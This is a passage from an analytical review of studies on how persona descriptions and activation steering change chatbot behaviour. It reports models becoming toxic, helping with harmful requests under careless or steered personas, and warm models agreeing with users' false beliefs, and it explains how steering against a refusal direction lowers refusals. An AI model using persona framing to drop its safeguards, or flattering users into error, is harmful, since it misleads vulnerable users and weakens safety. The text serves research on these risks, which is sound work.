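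Hostility is therefore most likely to persist in companion chatbots, because their users talk about feelings and often stay for hours. But a chatbot that drifts from its default persona during an emotional conversation may become mystical or too eager to agree, rather than hostile. GPT-4.1's conversations with rude users also show that provocation alone often isn't enough to make a chatbot hostile. Lasting hostility seems to need both a character with some tendency towards it and a user who keeps the quarrel going.

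### From possible harm to frequent harm

If the premises hold, a chatbot can do harm that nobody asked for, and an operator can't rule this out by checking the system prompt for unpleasant words. Describing the character's values in more detail should help because it leaves less for the model to fill in, much as the full story did for the half-French woman.

This doesn't mean the harm is common. The traits that accompany "bubbly" in the training text may be no worse than talkativeness, and the Assistant persona may outweigh any that are worse. A first hostile reply may be so rare that it matters little how long the hostility lasts. The premises don't establish how often any of this happens, so researchers have to count what chatbots do. The rates probably differ between words and between models. Researchers could sensibly start with descriptions that openly ask for hostility, because a harmless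 adjective is unlikely to do more harm than a direct request for it.

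## Experiments with hostile and careless descriptions

Directly asking a chatbot to be hostile usually works, at least on older models. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues gave 90 personas to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and collected more than half a million replies. Nine personas were plain descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person", 69 were well-known people, including dictators, journalists and athletes, and 12 were common names from six countries. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to copy the persona's style and choice of words.

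The model commented on more than 120 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. In the main results, the user asked it to say something *bad* about each one. The model also continued phrases from existing text, some of them already abusive. Separate software scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers sampled five comments for each persona and subject and used the highest score, so the figures describe the worst comment rather than a typical one. They also measured how often the model answered a request for something toxic instead of declining.

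| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Requests answered | Toxicity of continued phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| "A terrible person" | 0.64 | 94% | 0.49 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

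The study's best-known result is that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic. That figure comes from the plain descriptions, since 0.64 is almost six times 0.11. Those conversations included requests for nastiness in both the system prompt and the user's messages, so the harm came from a stated trait.

Named people had a weaker effect. Dictator personas made the comments about 3.6 times as toxic. When the chatbot continued phrases and nobody had asked for an insult, these personas less than doubled the toxicity, while "a bad person" raised it nearly fivefold. The effect of named people therefore seems to have depended partly on the user asking for an insult.

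These names still provide some evidence about implied traits. A prompt that names Muhammad Ali doesn't mention insults, yet it roughly tripled the toxicity of the comments, presumably because the model was trained on text about his taunts. Journalists aren't an obviously hostile group either, but the study's examples include an attack on a religion written in the persona of Andrew Breitbart, a combative political commentator.

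When told to play "a normal person", the model answered 38% of the requests for something toxic, compared with 13% when it was given no description, although its comments were hardly more toxic. Being told to play anyone at all may have weakened its refusals.

Deshpande and colleagues also found that, whatever the persona, the model was roughly three times as toxic about some groups, such as certain races, as about others. The persona changed how abusive the model was, but which groups it targeted seems to have depended mostly on the model itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

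### Careless and immoral characters in multiple-choice tests

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (September 2025), Fitz and colleagues tested moral judgement and knowledge instead of abusive language. They used the adjective lists of Serapio-García and colleagues, with "extremely" in front of each word for the high and low settings, and put these descriptions in the system prompts of five models. The models then took multiple-choice tests, one on general knowledge, one on popular misconceptions, and one on several kinds of moral judgement.

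The words for low conscientiousness, such as "careless", "lazy" and "negligent", did the most damage overall. The paper's text reports losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tests in three models, but its detailed scores show losses that large in only two, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4.1's score on a test of popular misconceptions fell from 83.2% to 44.4%, and its general knowledge score fell from 84.6% to 67.8%.

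That second drop makes the first one harder to interpret. The prompt asked the model to be extremely careless, so it may have answered wrongly because it was following the description, without any dishonesty or ill will. Fitz and colleagues also count lower scores on a test of hazardous knowledge as a safety loss, but a chatbot that gets fewer questions about biological weapons right is less useful to an attacker.

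Low agreeableness had a different effect. The table shows the percentage-point change on a test of commonsense morality, and then the change in general knowledge. The mixture combines low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism.

| Model | Low conscientiousness | Low agreeableness | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −32.7 / −16.8 | −30.1 / −0.8 | −26.4 / −0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | −21.8 / −8.0 | −28.6 / −4.4 | −22.0 / −2.9 |
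| Llama 3 8B | −11.7 / −4.6 | −20.0 / −10.9 | −12.6 / −5.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.8 / −2.7 | −20.2 / −1.4 | −12.6 / −1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.5 / −1.1 | −32.0 / −1.8 | −8.7 / −1.6 |

(The paper's discussion calls the first model GPT-4, but its methods list GPT-4.1.)

Fitz and colleagues emphasise the mixture, which cut GPT-4.1's moral score by 26.4 points while barely changing its general knowledge. They conclude that an attacker could use a personality prompt to make a model less ethical without making it less capable. The scores support the idea that moral answers can change separately from knowledge, at least in the larger models. But the words for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so giving immoral answers was part of following the prompt.

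Two results suggest that the models were playing a role. With the low-agreeableness words, all five models scored below 45% on the commonsense questions, which ask whether an action is wrong, although refusals and unreadable answers may have lowered the scores somewhat. A model that merely ignored morality would do no worse than guessing, which would score about 50%. GPT-4.1 also did almost as well as usual on three other moral tests, including 93.5% on a test about virtues, so it evidently still understood ethics even while it gave immoral answers about particular actions.

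In every model, low agreeableness alone did more damage to commonsense morality than the mixture of bad traits did. The difference was greatest in DeepSeek-V3, which lost 32.0 points with the unkind words but only 8.7 when careless and anxious words were added. GPT-4.1's knowledge also held up against the careless words when they were part of the mixture. The adjectives may have weakened each other's effects, much as some pairs of trait vectors collapsed in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

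Unkind and careless characters also behaved differently when a user disagreed with them. Fitz and colleagues challenged the models' answers to factual questions and counted how often the models backed down. GPT-4.1 backed down 9.5% of the time by default, 98.8% when described as careless, and 1.6% when described as unkind. A hostile chatbot may therefore flatter people less than a careless one, and a single safety score could hide both changes.

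The careless words seem to imply some traits they don't state. On a dark-triad questionnaire, Llama 3 70B's psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 3.89 out of 5 when its prompt contained only those words, and its agreeableness fell from 4.15 to 2.49. Part of the rise in psychopathy is probably built into the questionnaire, because psychologists count impulsiveness as part of psychopathy. GPT-4.1's psychopathy score rose only to 1.78, though the model also became less agreeable.

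These results all come from one way of writing the prompt. The researchers tested other versions only for conscientiousness, varying the tone, the order of the adjectives and other details. Across those versions, the gap between high and low conscientiousness averaged 14.3 points on commonsense morality, 13.5 on popular misconceptions and 4.0 on general knowledge. The effect is real, but usually smaller than the headline figures.

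### Extravert and neutral descriptions in the same tests

The same study tested a description of high extraversion, which is close to "bubbly". It includes the words "friendly", "talkative", "energetic" and "cheerful", and contains no harmful instructions. All five models scored lower with it on a test of popular misconceptions. GPT-4.1 lost 4.6 points, Llama 4 Maverick 6.8 and Llama 3 70B 9.4, while general knowledge scores fell by at most 3.8 points. A description of high agreeableness changed the misconceptions score by less than 2.5 points in either direction, so not every friendly persona causes such losses.

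Fitz and colleagues connect the loss to research in which extraverts were readier to deceive people for social gain. That is possible, but the test doesn't measure deception. Its wrong options are common misconceptions, such as old wives' tales, which a chatty character might repeat without meaning to mislead anyone. Four of the five models also scored slightly higher on commonsense morality as extraverts, which makes deception a less likely explanation.

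The questionnaire results look more alarming. With the extravert description, narcissism scores rose in every model, from 3.0–3.3 to 4.7–5. Psychopathy scores also rose in every model, from 1.33 to 2.89 in GPT-4.1, while Machiavellianism fell. The extravert persona may be less vain and callous than these scores imply. Narcissism questionnaires include items about enjoying attention and leading groups, which a bold and talkative character would naturally agree with, and the small gains in moral judgement suggest that the persona was not malicious.

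The results from the neutral setting give another reason to distrust these questionnaires. In this setting, the prompt described the model as neither high nor low on any of the five traits. Truthfulness improved in all five models, by between 1.9 and 12.1 points, with little loss of general knowledge. Yet GPT-4.1's psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 2.78 because the model, in its neutral persona, gave almost everything the middle rating. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaire would have concluded that neutrality made the model more callous.

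Fitz and colleagues suggest neutral personas as a practical safeguard. The gains in truthfulness are encouraging, but they may reflect caution more than honesty, since the right answer to a question about a myth is often the least exciting one. The neutral setting also lowered GPT-4.1's score by 3.6 points and Llama 4 Maverick's by 5.5 on one moral test, which compares how pleasant two situations are.

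### Harmful requests to 25 personas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested whether a character would help someone do harm, which multiple-choice answers don't show. They sent about 380 harmful requests to chatbots with 25 personas. The requests covered eight areas, including medicine, fraud, computer crime, violence and misinformation. Ten personas had a single trait at a high or low level, ten combined several traits, four represented the dark triad, and one was a neutral baseline. Each description was about 50 words long. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each reply was safe.

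For Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe-response rate averaged 17.3% over the 24 personas. With the neutral prompt it was 3.3%, which the paper also gives as the rate with no persona. The average conceals a wide range, as these rates for some of the personas show:

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
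| High extraversion | 5.6% | 19.3% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3% | 20.8% | 40.5% | 47.8% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| All three dark-triad traits | 31.3% | 50.2% | 30.7% | 41.3% |

Broadly the same personas were dangerous in every model. The rank correlation between any two models was at least 0.71, and it reached 0.96 between the two Qwen models. If the three companies' models had all learned similar associations from similar text, their results would probably agree like this, though similar post-training could also produce the agreement.

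In Llama and Gemma, the careless character was much more dangerous than the unkind one on this measure. This makes sense because an unkind person may well enjoy refusing a request, whereas a careless one doesn't consider whether helping is a good idea. For example, when someone asked Llama how to plagiarise without being caught, the careless persona wondered why anyone would want to, but gave some vague tips.

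It is debatable whether the operator asked for this harm. "Negligent" describes a person who ignores risks, so some lapses were to be expected, but it doesn't normally mean someone who helps with fraud. High neuroticism is a clearer case of an implied trait. It raised the unsafe-response rate to at least twice the baseline in all four models, and by more than seven times in three of them. Word lists for neuroticism tend to include "angry" and "impulsive" as well as "anxious", but a nervous or irritable person has no particular reason to help a stranger commit a crime.

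The neutral baseline prompt described the model as a helpful AI assistant, while the sample persona prompts described it as a person with certain qualities. Some of the increase may therefore come from leaving out the words "AI assistant". This can't explain much of the increase in Llama, because the agreeable persona also left them out and was slightly safer than the baseline. In the Qwen models, though, even the agreeable persona more than doubled the rate.

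The judge is another source of error. Three people who labelled 100 replies agreed with each other fairly well, and Llama Guard 3 matched the majority of three automated judges on 90.5% of a larger sample. But by the researchers' classification, 38% of the replies about violence that the judge marked as unsafe were refusals. They also found that many unsafe replies on computer crime and misinformation opened with a disclaimer and then complied, so an opening warning is little evidence that a reply is safe.

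### Combinations of harmless traits

Two of the personas could be the study's best evidence that harmless descriptions cause harm. "Calm Authority" combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism, which is roughly what a company might want from a customer service agent. "Calm Manipulator" has an ominous name, but its listed traits are high openness, high extraversion and low neuroticism, which amount to being imaginative, lively and calm.

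| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low neuroticism alone | 5.9% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Calm Authority | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| Calm Manipulator | 21.3% | 52.3% | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Calmness, organisation and kindness were each fairly safe on their own, but combining them in the Calm Authority persona gave Gemma an unsafe-response rate of nearly 48%, higher than the careless persona's. If the Calm Authority prompt contained only pleasant adjectives, a harmless-looking description undid much of the model's safety training.

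The personas' names may be a simpler explanation for these rates. The prompts for the dark-triad personas included their names as well as their adjectives, and a prompt that called the model a manipulator would be a request for manipulation. The sample prompt for the organised and kind persona contains only adjectives, which suggests that the other combinations had no names in them. But the five sample prompts in the paper's appendix don't include Calm Authority or Calm Manipulator, so it is unclear whether the rates came from the pleasant traits or from words such as "authority" and "manipulator". Li and colleagues refer readers to their code for the full set of prompts, so this would be easy to check.

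The single traits give weaker but cleaner evidence. High extraversion, the trait associated with "bubbly", raised the rate in all four models, by 2.3 to 8.7 percentage points over the neutral prompt. High openness, associated with "intelligent", raised it by 22.1 points in Gemma and by 6.5 to 10.2 points in the others. Most replies remained safe, and the difference in baselines could account for part of the rise, but operators have some reason to test either kind of description before using it. Other experiments have found that extravert and agreeable prompts make a model's language less toxic, so a model may help with harmful requests more often without sounding ruder.

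### Reasoning models

Reasoning before answering didn't prevent models from giving unsafe responses under persona prompts. Li and colleagues tested two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten personas, and found unsafe-response rates of 23.3% for QwQ and 21.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Seven of the ten personas had careless, anxious or hostile traits, so these averages aren't directly comparable with the 17.3% for Llama.

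Longer reasoning didn't make the models safer either. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for much longer than QwQ, with similar results. The researchers searched the reasoning for phrases that suggested certain steps, such as recalling a rule or justifying a decision. The careless persona made DeepSeek-R1 justify going along with requests more often, and the agreeable persona made it do so less often. QwQ mentioned rules and corrected itself more often. Searching for phrases is a crude way to study reasoning, though, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

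### Example dialogues as a safeguard

An operator who wants an unusual persona can make it safer by adding examples. Li and colleagues put five short conversations after the description, each showing the character dealing with something harmless, such as a daily routine or a work project. The change in the average unsafe-response rate depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Description only | With example dialogues |
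|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.5% | 14.3% |

In Gemma, the example dialogues reduced the danger of the careless persona from 42.0% to 1.7%. In the larger Qwen3.5 model, it fell only from 47.0% to 37.2%. Example dialogues are easy to add and worth trying, but an operator can't assume they will work in a particular model without testing it.

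One explanation, from the inference account, is that the examples show ordinary, decent behaviour, which supplies some of what the adjectives leave out. The careless person in the examples forgets appointments but doesn't help anyone with fraud. Another explanation is that any harmless conversation moves the model back towards its usual role, whoever is speaking.

To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues gave Llama neutral examples with no persona. The unsafe-response rate was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% baseline, so they concluded that the examples themselves make the model safer. But they ran this control once for each of the 25 personas, supposedly with the same neutral examples. The rate should have been nearly the same each time, yet it was 9.1% in the runs for the careless persona and 0.6% in those for the agreeable ones. They suggest that neutral examples contain hints of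 personality, but that wouldn't explain why identical examples produced different rates. Perhaps some of the persona descriptions remained in the prompts. If so, the control doesn't measure what the examples do without a persona, though it would still suggest that neutral examples are enough to protect against a bad description.

### When steering makes a kind persona dangerous

A persona that is safe when described in a prompt can be dangerous when produced by activation steering. The "Conscientious Cooperator", whose prompt used words such as "organized", "thorough" and "kind", gave unsafe responses 3.7% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. When Li and colleagues replaced the description with activation steering towards the same two traits, the rate rose to 81.8%, the highest of any persona in that model. The replies were mostly coherent. When asked the question about plagiarism, the prompted character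 politely declined, while the steered one cheerfully gave a numbered list of strategies.

One possible explanation is that the steering was stronger than the prompt. To check, the researchers had another model rate how strongly replies to 50 everyday prompts showed the personas. Of the five steering strengths they tried, the one used in the main experiment matched prompting most closely overall. The match was rougher for the Conscientious Cooperator than for the other two personas they checked. However, the Conscientious Cooperator was more dangerous than the careless persona at every strength, including a quarter of the usual one.

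Their own explanation is geometric. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, so moving the activations the opposite way makes the model refuse less. Li and colleagues steered with

h ← h + α Σ dₜvₜ

where h is the activations at one layer, vₜ is the direction for trait t, scaled to length one, dₜ is +1 to raise the trait or −1 to lower it, and α is the strength. If r is the refusal direction, also of length one, this moves the activations along r by

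α Σ dₜ cos(vₜ, r)

The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. A trait with a negative cosine pushes the model away from refusal when steering raises it, and towards refusal when steering lowers it. In Llama, the average cosines and the unsafe-response rates were:

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Rate when raised | Rate when lowered |
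|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The explanation correctly predicts which of the two rates is higher for four of the five traits. It fails only for extraversion, where the cosine is close to zero. Llama might have learned this connection because much of post-training rewards thorough and obliging answers, and refusals are neither thorough nor obliging.

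But the geometry explains the order of the rates better than their size. Lowering conscientiousness should have pushed the model towards refusal and made it safer than usual, but it was unsafe 29.5% of the time, about nine times the baseline rate. Every steered persona was unsafe more often than the baseline. Steering in almost any direction may disrupt Llama's safety training. A comparison with random directions would help to test this.

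Combinations of traits are a bigger problem for the theory. The "Reckless Antagonist" has low conscientiousness and low agreeableness, so it is steered in exactly the opposite direction from the Conscientious Cooperator. The cosines predict a shift of about 0.27 away from refusal for the cooperator and the same distance towards refusal for the antagonist. Their unsafe-response rates were 81.8% and 73.0%. If opposite movements have nearly the same result, movement along the refusal direction can't be the main cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their linear model doesn't fully capture combinations, and describe it as a partial account of one language model.

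The effect also doesn't appear in every model. It did appear in DeepSeek-R1, where the steered cooperator was the most dangerous of ten personas, unsafe 60.0% of the time. But the steering was four times as strong, which made even the neutral condition unsafe 28.8% of the time. In Qwen3.5 9B, the five traits had the same signs as in Llama, but steering produced an average unsafe rate of only 9.4%.

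Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen3.5 model resist this kind of steering, because their rates hardly varied between personas. But Gemma's average rate under steering was 10.8%, almost the same as the 10.7% with its neutral prompt, so the steering may have been too weak to have any effect. Models differ in the size of their activations, so steering of the same strength may have a large effect on one model and almost none on another. The researchers matched the strength of steering to that of prompting only in Llama.

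Steering also has limited relevance to an operator who writes adjectives in a system prompt, because prompting a model with words like "organized" and "kind" isn't much like adding the corresponding directions to its activations. In Llama, persona prompts with and without example dialogues produced similar activations, with average cosines of 0.83 to 0.92. Between prompting and steering, the averages were only about 0.5, and they fell below 0.2 at some layers.

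## Experiments with cheerful, warm and expert descriptions

Harm from descriptions like "bubbly", "warm" or "expert" is better evidence that the model adds bad traits the operator didn't ask for than harm from "careless", which does ask for some of the resulting behavior. Extravert descriptions have already produced some signs of this. The one Fitz and colleagues used lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, and the one Li and colleagues used made models slightly more likely to help with harmful requests. Other experiments with pleasant descriptions have measured abuse, prejudice, flattery and factual error, and the results vary greatly between these harms.

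### Abusive language and prejudice

The evidence on abuse is mostly reassuring. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion (the X), agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty-humility is the main addition to the Big Five. People who score low on it flatter others for advantage, break rules for profit and think themselves important, which resembles the dark triad.

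The researchers wrote a high and a low description for each trait, each a sentence listing four qualities, and gave them to GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The highly extraverted character feels good about themselves, leads groups confidently, enjoys social gatherings and has plenty of enthusiasm and energy. This description is close to "bubbly" and doesn't mention treating people well or badly.

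In one test, the models continued 1,199 sentence openings from the web, chosen because they tend to provoke abuse. Software rated each continuation for toxicity, from 0 to 100, and classed its mood as positive, negative or neither. With no description, the three models had an average toxicity of 20.2, and 25% of their continuations were positive. The averages with each description were:

| Trait | Toxicity, high | Toxicity, low | Positive, high | Positive, low |
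|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 12.0 | 13.8 | 42% | 67% |
| Emotionality | 12.5 | 20.7 | 32% | 15% |
| Extraversion | 11.6 | 14.2 | 71% | 23% |
| Agreeableness | 8.7 | 33.8 | 54% | 13% |
| Conscientiousness | 14.6 | 18.1 | 39% | 29% |
| Openness | 12.5 | 19.0 | 56% | 17% |

High agreeableness reduced toxicity the most, from 20.2 to 8.7. The paper calls this a reduction of 11.47%, but it is a fall of 11.47 points, which more than halved toxicity. The agreeable description mentions controlling one's temper, so the result reflects a trait the model was given. The extravert description mentions nothing similar, yet toxicity fell by 8.6 points and the share of positive replies rose by 45 points. The model may have inferred that an extravert is also good-tempered.

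Some of this improvement probably has little to do with cheerfulness, because ten of the twelve descriptions lowered toxicity. One of the ten described a character low in extraversion, who feels unpopular, awkward and not very lively. Perhaps any description of a person weakens the influence of the nasty sentence the model has to finish. The fairer comparison is between the cheerful character and the awkward one, which differ by only 2.6 points.

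A low toxicity score also doesn't make a character trustworthy. The description for low honesty-humility asked for a self-important flatterer who breaks rules for profit, and this character was less toxic than the models were with no description. On a second set of openings, about subjects such as professions and religions, 91% of its continuations were positive, compared with 30% by default. When GPT-4o mini, playing the flatterer, had to finish a rude sentence about people who call the speaker out, it called them geniuses. The software rated this reply as pleasant and harmless. It would presumably rate any charming but dishonest character the same way, so the extravert's good score doesn't show whether the extravert is honest.

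Wang, Li and colleagues also tested for prejudice, using 29,246 multiple-choice questions about situations involving people from two different groups. The passages don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". The score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × B/N − 1)

where N is the number of answers that pick one of the groups and B is the number of those that follow the stereotype. A model that chooses "unknown" 90% of the time and follows the stereotype in 60% of its other answers scores 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

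The extravert description changed the average scores very little. GPT-4o mini's fell from 1.55% to 0.47%, Llama's from 1.50% to 1.31%, and Qwen's from −0.07% to −0.61%, which is slightly against the stereotypes. High openness, the trait associated with "intelligent", raised Llama's average to 2.44% and its score for prejudice about disability from 6.0% to 14.8%. The disability increase is large, but it is in one of almost 400 scores in the study, and GPT-4o mini's score on the same questions rose much less.

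### Models trained to be warm

A friendly character is more likely to mislead users than to abuse them. Friendly people soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting someone who is upset. A model trained on human writing may have learned to associate warmth with this kind of tact. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested that prediction in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*.

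The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, without giving the models a new identity. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

To check that the training had worked, they used a measure that compares two kinds of speaker. In outline, it is

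warmth = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

where an older model, GPT-2, supplies the probabilities, and other pairs of speakers, such as a mentor and an examiner, stand in for the friend and the stranger. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters agreed that the new versions were warmer.

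They then asked both versions questions with known answers, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warm models made more mistakes on all four tasks, from 4.9 percentage points more on general knowledge to 8.6 more on medicine. The researchers repeated the questions with an added remark about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or what was at stake, and with a wrong guess at the answer. These are the differences between the warm and original models:

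| Question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| No remark added | 7.4 points |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 points |
| User is sad | 11.9 points |
| User defers to the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 points |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

(The figures come from several statistical models, so differences of less than a point mean little. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the harder conditions rather than the average.)

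Among single remarks, those expressing sadness made the largest difference, while those expressing anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference. This matters for companion chatbots because the people most likely to confide in them are also those who get the worst answers from a warm model. In an illustration from the paper, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's web page for the study (2026) has a more dangerous example. Most models explain that coughing won't stop a heart attack, but a warm one may call coughing an interesting response and describe how it could help.

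Flattery explains only part of the warm models' loss of accuracy. Their error rate was about 11 points higher than the original models' when the user stated a wrong belief, and 6.8 points higher when the user stated none. So more than half of the extra mistakes would probably have happened even if the user had stated no belief. The warm models had also kept most of their knowledge. All five did about as well as before on school mathematics, and four did on standard tests of knowledge. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training for warmth changes how a model trades accuracy against other aims when it writes freely, though they don't know which features of a question trigger this.

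The warm models didn't become hostile, and they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who checked only refusals and exam scores would have concluded that the training was harmless.

### Whether warmth itself causes the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers tested other explanations for the extra errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but allowing for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause.

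This doesn't quite settle whether the errors were unrequested. The researchers' definition of a warm style included "validating language", and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may easily go on to validate their opinions. Agreeing with a sad user that the Earth is flat would then be an exaggerated form of a stated trait. The errors on plain questions are harder to explain this way, since those questions contained no opinion to validate. GPT-4o might have dropped some corrections and caveats while rewriting the replies, despite its instructions. To check, the researchers compared 50 of the more than 3,600 rewritten messages with the originals.

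### Warmth from a prompt

An operator who writes "warm" in a system prompt doesn't retrain the model, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also repeated their tests on the original models with warmth instructions in the system prompt. Their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, covered Qwen and Llama 70B, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. Accuracy fell again, but by smaller amounts and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, of up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama, came when users stated wrong beliefs.

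This is some of the best evidence that a pleasant description can do harm, because changing the prompt harmed the content of the answers rather than their tone. Its weakness is that the prompts contained the full warmth instructions, not just one adjective. OpenAI's claim that a ChatGPT personality changes only how the chatbot communicates now looks doubtful as a general rule, though none of these studies tested ChatGPT's Friendly setting. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better.

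Results are more mixed for personas that act as characters. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of the 13 models tested. The average effect size was 0.757, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. In gpt-oss-20b, more agreeable personas were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.475. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with the user every time, so no persona could make it more sycophantic.

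More surprisingly, taking on a persona often made a model less sycophantic than it was with no persona. The paper's explanation is that a definite character helps the model keep its position when a user pushes back. If so, an agreeable character may flatter more than a grumpy one but still less than the default chatbot. Whether "agreeable" counts as harmful then depends on what the operator would have used instead. Differences between models may also help explain why Han and colleagues found so little effect of agreeable words on sycophancy in their pooled results.

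### Expert personas

People often tell a chatbot that it is an expert in the hope of getting better answers. The inference account gives some reason to expect this to work, as Nardo argued for words like "smart". In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested the practice on six small open models, using 12 personas, eight of them specialists such as a mathematician or a software engineer. Each persona came in three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to about 150 tokens of praise and advice.

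On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the short labels and to 66.3% with the long descriptions. The researchers counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The model didn't write any text, so a pompous or long-winded style can't explain the loss.

It isn't clear that expertise caused the loss, though. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen's score was 71.7% by default, 69.0% with the expert that matched the subject, and 66.9% on average across all 12 personas. The matched expert lowered the score less than the average persona did, as one would hope if the model followed the description. Llama 3.1 8B lost much more, falling from 68.4% to 46.3% with matched personas. For social science questions, the matched persona was a capable and helpful assistant,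 and Llama's score dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%. A persona that knew no social science could still get 25% by guessing, so the prompt must have disrupted how the model answers the test.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. This fits their results on written answers, which another model marked out of ten. Personas raised marks by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science, apparently because the answers were better organised, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The mathematics persona made Mistral 7B fail an easy question about the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without the persona, the model correctly noted that only one of the 36 outcomes is too low.

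An expert persona can also make a wrong answer look better. When Mistral marked its own work, it rated the mathematician's answers above its ordinary ones 68% of the time. A separate, stronger model gave the mathematician's answers an average of 6.10 out of 10 and the ordinary ones 9.05. The researchers found that Mistral favoured longer, step-by-step answers even when they were wrong. A user who can't check the mathematics could make the same mistake, so words like "expert" seem to me more likely to make a chatbot confidently wrong than malicious.

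### Safety monitors

One of the 12 personas was a "safety monitor", an expert in spotting harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, the long version of this persona raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%. The label "You are a safety monitor" alone gave about half that gain. So a description can make a chatbot's conduct safer as well as less safe.

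The headline figures are less exact than they look. The researchers used only 79 of the prompts, so the rise amounts to 14 more refusals, and by the usual formula for two independent proportions, the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. The paper's main table instead gives 55.7% and 69.6%. It lists 53.2% for an empty system prompt, which suggests that the larger gain was measured against the empty prompt. The model also judged its own replies. On two other sets of harmful requests, refusals rose by 4.8 and 2.4 points.

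The same self-marking makes some of the other results doubtful. Two reasoning models apparently refused almost none of the harmful requests, whatever the persona. Hu and colleagues think training these models to reason had erased their safety training, but a model that can't judge refusals reliably would produce the same figures. Hu and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so the monitor may have become safer partly by refusing things it should have answered.

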